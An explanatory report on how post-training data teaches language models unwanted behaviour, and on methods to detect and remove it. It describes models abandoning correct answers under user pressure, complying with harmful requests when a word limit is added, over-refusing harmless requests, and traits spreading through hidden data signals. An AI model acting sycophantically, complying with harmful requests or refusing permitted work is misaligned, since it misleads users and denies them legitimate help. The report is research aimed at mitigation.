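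This part of the study is less convincing than the tests. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths word problems, and a typical one is about a Mr. Johnson weighing his cows. The direction may therefore reflect cheerful wording or named characters as well as sycophancy. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the stages, because preference training uses the difference between two responses. The chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so the pairs did favour the direction.

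SFT could also pass on rater preferences from the training of other models. Much of the SFT data for these three models was written by stronger models that had already been through preference training. The usual explanation could then hold for those stronger models but not for the three that learned from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

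Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect in Olmo 3, which abandoned 12% of its correct answers before DPO and 32% afterwards, although none of the preference pairs directly trained it to do this. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with several turns. A search found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and none of the chosen responses abandoned a correct answer.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 check every pair for a more general preference for agreement. Chosen responses endorsed the user's position 5.9% of the time and rejected ones 6.4%. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false assumption, it was the chosen one in 10.6% of cases. An audit like Meta's would have found nothing wrong with this dataset, so a clean audit doesn't prove that a dataset is safe to train on.

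Blank and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the delta-learning half of the data, where DPO can learn any consistent difference between the chosen writer (the stronger model) and the rejected writer (the weaker one). Let p_C(y) be the probability that the chosen writer produces response y, and p_R(y) the probability that the rejected writer does. The reward that best explains the labels is:

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

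Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability that the chosen writer wrote one response and the rejected writer wrote the other. To apply it to sycophancy, Blank and colleagues replaced the two probabilities with the rates at which the writers abandon correct answers. The larger Qwen model abandons them 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%, which gives ln(13.6 / 0.6), or about 3.1. The substitution is only an approximation because the pairs contain no abandoned answers.

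They tested the idea by training 15 versions of Olmo 3 on pairs from different writers. The table shows eight of these versions. Before DPO, the rate was 12.5%.

| Chosen writer (its rate) | Rejected writer (its rate) | Log-ratio | Olmo 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
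| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The ratio between the writers mattered more than how sycophantic the chosen writer was. Llama 3.1 8B gives way 45% of the time and Qwen3 14B 5% of the time, but pairs with Llama as the chosen writer produced a less sycophantic model than pairs with Qwen as the chosen writer. Across the 15 versions, the log-ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in sycophancy.

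It isn't the whole explanation, though. Qwen3 14B, the stronger writer, is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, so choosing its responses should have lowered the model's rate of sycophancy a little, but the rate nearly doubled. The OLMo 2 writers are better evidence for the log-ratio, because the stronger one is less sycophantic and choosing its responses left the rate almost unchanged.

Reversing the labels, as in the last row, isn't a practical remedy, because it also trains the model to write like a tiny model. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, partly because about a fifth of the answers no longer contained a readable choice.

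### Why removing 60,000 pairs didn't help

Blank and colleagues ranked Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs using a data attribution method, which estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. Removing the top 60,000 didn't reduce the rate, although the same method had worked on a different behaviour. This suggests that the problem didn't come from a few thousand bad pairs.

Training on random samples of the delta-learning pairs explains why:

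| Random pairs used for DPO | Rate of abandoning correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Any set of about 75,000 pairs produces nearly the full effect. Olmo 3 has 125,000 delta-learning pairs, so even if every pair the filter removed had been one of these, 65,000 would have remained. Going by the table, that is enough for a rate close to 30%. To bring the rate back to near 12.5%, the developer would have to discard almost all of these pairs and lose most of what DPO was supposed to teach.

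Blank and colleagues also tried to find the most harmful pairs. They instructed a model to yield to social pressure and selected the 25,000 pairs where this instruction most increased the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Training on these pairs with Olmo 3's own settings made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. Each pair seems to contribute a tiny amount, perhaps through small, still unidentified differences in style or confidence that correlate with how the two writers respond to pressure.

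### Why the studies disagree about Olmo 3

Two studies, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Blank and colleagues, tested the same versions of Olmo 3. Preference training raised the rate of abandoning correct answers by 3 points in one study and 19 in the other. Much of the gap between the studies probably comes from differences in what the simulated user says.

In Yang and colleagues' test, the user always proposes a specific wrong answer, as in "No, it needs water every morning." In Blank and colleagues' main test, the user objects without suggesting an alternative, as in "That's wrong! Try again." When Blank and colleagues had the user name a wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. SFT had already made the model adopt almost any wrong answer the user offered, so DPO had little room to raise that rate. In the main test, DPO made the model abandon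 right answers even though the user offered no alternative.

The studies also used different questions. Blank and colleagues used only questions that all 49 models in their study had answered correctly, about 7% of the original test, so most were easy. Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions. Preference training made Olmo 3 give way more often in maths (53.5%, up from 46.9%) but less often in medicine (82.2%, down from 86.7%), so the two changes partly cancelled out.

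Yang and colleagues' conclusion covers three models with different preference data. For Tülu 3, both studies found that preference training lowered the rate of sycophancy, from 50.9% to 45.1% in Yang and colleagues' study and from 11.4% to 7.0% in Blank and colleagues'. Tülu 3's developers had an LLM judge choose between responses from many models. When Blank and colleagues instead trained the same SFT model on delta-learning pairs for the same prompts, the rate rose to 27%. Preference training can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on how the developer makes the pairs.

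SmolLM3 fits this pattern less well. Its sycophancy fell, even though one of its two preference datasets, judging by the dataset's name, pairs the same Qwen models as Olmo 3's. However, that dataset contains responses with written-out reasoning, and Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 with reasoning switched off.

### Which selection choices matter

The evidence is strongest for the choice of models that write preference pairs, because Blank and colleagues changed the writers while keeping the prompts and the starting model the same. A developer can measure how often each writer abandons a correct answer and avoid pairs in which the writer of the chosen response does so far more often than the writer of the rejected one. Having a judge pick from many models is safer, but training on only the judged half of Olmo 3's pairs still raised the rate of abandoning correct answers to 21%, possibly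 because the larger models that tend to win comparisons are often more sycophantic.

There is also good evidence that some SFT data makes models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues show when sycophancy appears but not which examples cause it. The warmth experiment is more direct, because SFT on the friendlier rewrites made models agree with false beliefs more often. Developers should therefore test for sycophancy before preference training. If the model already gives way 97% of the time when a user names a wrong answer, it may be too late to fix this by changing the preference pairs.

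Rubrics have been shown to have a small effect on sycophancy, but only in one small model and with values chosen to produce it. They are also the easiest thing to fix, because a developer can delete any line that rewards agreement for its own sake and add one that rewards polite correction.

The claim that raters make models sycophantic is the least certain. Meta's team didn't train a model on the preferences it measured, and OpenAI changed several things at once. To test the claim directly, researchers could have users and independent raters judge the same responses to the users' claims, then train one model on each set of choices. Until then, it would be sensible to use thumbs-up ratings as evidence of whether users liked a response, and to have someone else check whether the user was right.

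## Finding and removing examples that teach unwanted behaviour

A developer may discover only after training that a model has become worse at refusing harmful requests or quicker to agree with users. The developer can then audit the training data in five steps:

1. Describe what the data rewards.
2. Predict how training on it will change the model.
3. Find the examples responsible and drop, relabel or replace them.
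4. Retrain from the same starting point.
5. Test the new model for the unwanted behaviour and for side effects.

The first two steps can also be done before any training. A text search may find the unwanted examples if they contain particular words, as when OpenAI filtered out data that mentioned goblins, but most behaviours are harder to search for.

### Describing what the data rewards

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe preference data without deciding in advance what to look for. They turn each response into an embedding (a list of numbers) and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. If basil answer A had the embedding (0.7, 0.1) and the gushing answer B had (0.2, 0.6), the difference would be (0.5, −0.5). Real embeddings are much longer. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32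 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit pushes each feature toward a single recognisable difference, such as giving more concrete advice.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and names it. Another model uses the name to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the labels match its values better than chance. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

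P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

Here β measures the feature's effect when the difference in length between the two responses is held fixed. The table shows some of these effects as changes in the win rate.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
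| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

A developer who combined Chatbot Arena with HH-RLHF would therefore train on conflicting preferences about refusals. Political preference probably doesn't explain the sustainability result, since most of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise responses that mention sustainability where it is relevant.

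The features predict people's choices better than guessing, with about two-thirds of the improvement a reward model achieves. They are only correlated with those choices, so raters may have disliked something else that tends to appear alongside a named feature. Movva and colleagues left out most questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems, because embeddings represent correctness poorly.

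### Relabelling 1,000 pairs

In the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response usually refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the result. The swap raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Its accuracy on other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error.

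This is the 37% safety gain reported in the abstract, meaning 37 percentage points. It is a large gain for 1,000 labels, but the improved reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues didn't use it to train a chat model. They also compared relabelling only with leaving the labels alone, so the experiment can't show whether dropping the same pairs would have worked as well.

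### Predicting the effect of training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether this kind of description predicts what a model will learn. They used a sparse autoencoder on a Llama model's internal activity to find groups of features that were stronger in the chosen responses of Olmo 3's preference data. They trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. They explained 58% for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from the training dataset, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts may be worse.

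The method revealed pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and DPO did make the model less safe on standard tests. It also revealed small groups of pairs that rewarded flattery in answers about physics, and others that rewarded links to sensitive resources. Most of the links the trained model produced were invented.

Similar features can describe the difference between any two datasets, such as a pool before and after filtering. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Nick and Lily compared the responses of two models this way using 0.7 million tokens of language-model processing, while a language model that read the responses directly needed 3.3 million. The feature names can mislead, so somebody still has to read the examples. When they had a model rewrite responses to sound more organised, one of the top three differences was labelled as technology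 terms starting with Q.

### Influence functions

Once a developer knows which behaviour to remove, data attribution can estimate which training examples caused it. Moderation classifiers are the usual alternative, but they recognise only predefined categories of harm, as *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026) points out.

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, which would take far too much compute. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients:

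influence of example z = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(z)

φ is a number that measures the behaviour, ∇φ is its gradient, and ∇loss(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on the example. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves as the parameters change. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place and a single example can't move them much.

Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇φ is (1, 1), and H has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One example has the gradient (−4, 0) and another has (0, −2). Their influences are 0.5 and 2, but without H they would be 4 and 2, which would reverse their order. A real model's H has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC.

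### Persona vectors and cheaper scores

Influence functions often pick examples that share words with the test question rather than examples that show the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces φ with the strength of a direction in the model's activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) computes such a direction, a vector v for a trait such as flattery, by subtracting the model's average activations without the trait from its average activations with it.

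The vector also allows two much cheaper scores. In these formulas, a is the model's average activation while it reads a response:

projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

vector filter = v · a(training response)

If a training response scores 0.8 for flattery and the model's own answer would score 0.7, the projection difference is only 0.1, because the model has little left to learn from the example. The vector filter would still flag it. But it doesn't require the model to answer every prompt in the dataset, which makes it faster. Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 examples:

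| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures exclude the time needed to estimate H. Kowal and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, such as sound and dangerous medical advice, and used each method to remove the worst examples. Concept Influence worked best overall. The scores that need little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were maths mistakes and the test was for malicious answers.

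### Probes and the 30,000 pairs

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a fault that arose naturally in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added an instruction about format. For example, both the SFT and DPO versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the user added "no more than 50 words", the SFT version still refused every time, but the DPO version complied 95% of the time.

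Xiao and Aranguri found 150 prompts on which the two versions differed in this way. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful response, and they averaged the results into one vector, the probe. They made a similar vector for each of the 378,000 preference pairs by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's. The pairs whose vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction were the suspects. They then changed the data and repeated DPO:

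| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Drop the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the probe | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Drop every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% |

When Xiao and Aranguri dropped this many pairs, choosing them with an LLM judge's ratings or a gradient method based on LESS reduced the behaviour less than choosing them with the probe. Both methods did better than the probe when fewer pairs were dropped. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include finding the 150 prompts, which involved generating and scoring roughly 3 million responses. A developer who already has examples of the fault can skip most of that work.

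Swapping labels slightly lowered the score on school maths. Both dropping and swapping slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. The increase in refusals isn't surprising, because one of the five highest-ranked pairs was about a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many people would consider acceptable.

The method in the last row of the table removes far more data than the one in the first. Twenty models wrote the responses, and if each wrote equally many, dropping four models would remove about 37% of the pairs, while dropping the 30,000 removes 8%. Still, the result suggests that dropping certain models' responses is a simple remedy for developers who record which model wrote each one.

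### Which method finds the right examples

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tested the methods on a dataset in which they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which bad examples on one subject make a model behave badly on others. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it identified as most responsible.

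| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |

The LLM judge did best because risky advice is easy to recognise by reading. EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples removed isn't a reliable measure of success.

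*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Dropping a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Dropping the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to 40%, and dropping the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each test 12 times with different random seeds. A classifier that rates how harmful a text is captured only part of the difference.

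The gain was only 5 points because the remaining examples were still bad advice, and a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as all of it. Attribution is therefore most useful for choosing among examples that look equally bad, while a judge is better for separating bad examples from good ones. The attribution scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so a developer should recompute them for a new model.

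### Behaviours that survive filtering

When Rosser and Lee moved on to ordinary SFT data, filtering mostly failed. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Dropping the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest was generally no better than dropping the same number at random, except when the behaviour was refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model validate feelings any less. Deleting all the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

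The model may have learned these habits before SFT. A late phase of Olmo 3's pretraining includes chat data and worked solutions, and Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT on almost anything brings out an assistant character that already has the habits. Training only on coding problems still produced most of the habits, though not refusal. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before that late phase.

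The experiment used about 1% of Olmo 3's SFT data and trained only a small add-on to the model. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed a test for usable assistant behaviour, compared with 98% for the released model. Full training might teach more of these habits during SFT and make them easier to filter. But when Blank and colleagues tested Xiao and Aranguri's method on Olmo 3's preference data, it also failed to remove sycophancy, so small-scale training can't be the only reason filtering fails.

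### Changing the training instead of the data

Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering out examples with three methods that keep an example but stop the model from learning one of its traits. For example, the chosen answers about basil might tend to be overly enthusiastic.

- **Reward shaping** subtracts a penalty for gushing from the reward: r′ = r − λ × s, where s measures the gushing and λ sets the strength. With λ at 1, a gushing answer with a reward of 2.0 and an s of 1.5 falls to 0.5. A plain answer with a reward of 1.8 and an s of 0.1 falls only to 1.7 and now ranks higher.
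- **Steering during training** adds the direction for gushing to the model's activations. The model is then already likely to gush, so it has less reason to change its parameters. The developer removes the addition after training.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to gush to the training prompts. The model learns to associate gushing with the instruction, which users won't give.

To test the methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as goblin references, cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts. In this test they filtered individual tokens, because dropping every planted example would have restored the original dataset. All the methods reduced the traits, but filtering was less reliable for broad ones. Goblin references consist of a few words that a filter can remove, while cheerfulness is spread over the whole response. The result doesn't show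 how well dropping whole examples works on a broad trait.

In safety experiments on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only remove what some examples teach, but a stronger penalty on compliance can make the model refuse more than the data would teach it to. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement in these experiments, although it had worked on the planted traits.

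None of the methods could reliably isolate closely related traits. Penalising bold text often reduced tables and emojis too. For flattery about physics, even the best method brought no statistically significant improvement. The SFT model was already sycophantic, and a very strong penalty lowered its accuracy without making it less sycophantic than before DPO. Filtering questionable fan fiction out of the preference data also solved only part of the problem, possibly because the SFT data contained far more of it.

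### Subliminal learning

Examples can also teach a trait that nobody could detect by reading them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that didn't follow a strict number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy said "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment also spread this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

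The effect generally required both models to start from the same base model or closely matched ones. Numbers from a different model family usually had no effect. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If two models start with the same parameters and one then changes slightly, a small enough training step on any of the changed model's output moves the other in a similar direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Showing the numbers to a model in its prompt didn't pass on the preference, so a careful reader could not have decoded the trait from them.

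Using a different base model is therefore a sensible precaution for SFT, but it doesn't always protect against unwanted effects in preference training. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, DPO on neutral-looking pairs written by Qwen models made Olmo 3 more sycophantic, although the two families don't share a base model. They got the same result with six other preference-training methods.

### When to drop, relabel, rebalance or regenerate

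The right remedy depends on how the data teaches the behaviour:

| What the developer finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Some examples clearly show the behaviour | Drop them |
| In most of the flagged pairs, reviewers prefer the rejected response | Relabel the pairs they have confirmed |
| The examples are acceptable, but a trait appears too often in chosen responses | Rebalance by adding pairs in which it loses, or use reward shaping |
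| No example shows the behaviour, but it changes with the model that wrote the responses | Regenerate the responses with another model |
| The model had the behaviour before this training stage | Repair the earlier stage |

Relabelling only makes sense for preference pairs, because an SFT example has no second response to swap in. It also requires more certainty than dropping, because swapping a correct label makes it wrong. Suppose a method flags 1,000 pairs and 800 have the wrong label. Swapping every label would correct those 800 but make the other 200 wrong, whereas dropping the pairs would remove all 1,000 from training. If only 400 labels were wrong, swapping them all would make the 600 correct ones wrong. A developer who can't review every flagged pair should check a random sample first, and drop the pairs if about half the labels in the sample are wrong.

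Whatever the remedy, the developer should retrain from the same checkpoint and compare the result with models trained after random removal of the same number of examples. The test prompts shouldn't include any that helped to find the examples. Suppose a model writes fake reviews of rival plant shops, and the developer flags 10,000 pairs. These results are invented:

| Change to the data | Writes the fake review | Refuses harmless requests | Maths score |
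|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 75% |
| Drop 10,000 random pairs, three runs | 37% to 42% | 4% to 5% | 74% to 76% |
| Drop the flagged pairs, three runs | 17% to 20% | 4% to 5% | 74% to 76% |
| Relabel the flagged pairs, three runs | 9% to 12% | 11% to 13% | 72% to 74% |

Dropping the pairs worked, since every run did much better than random removal and caused no new side effects. Relabelling reduced the fake reviews further but nearly tripled refusals of harmless requests, so the developer should keep the third model or relabel only the pairs that reviewers have confirmed.

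The developer can also confirm the cause by adding the removed examples to a dataset that doesn't produce the behaviour and training on the combination. When Rosser and Lee added the examples most associated with refusal to their coding-only data, the model began to refuse harmful requests.
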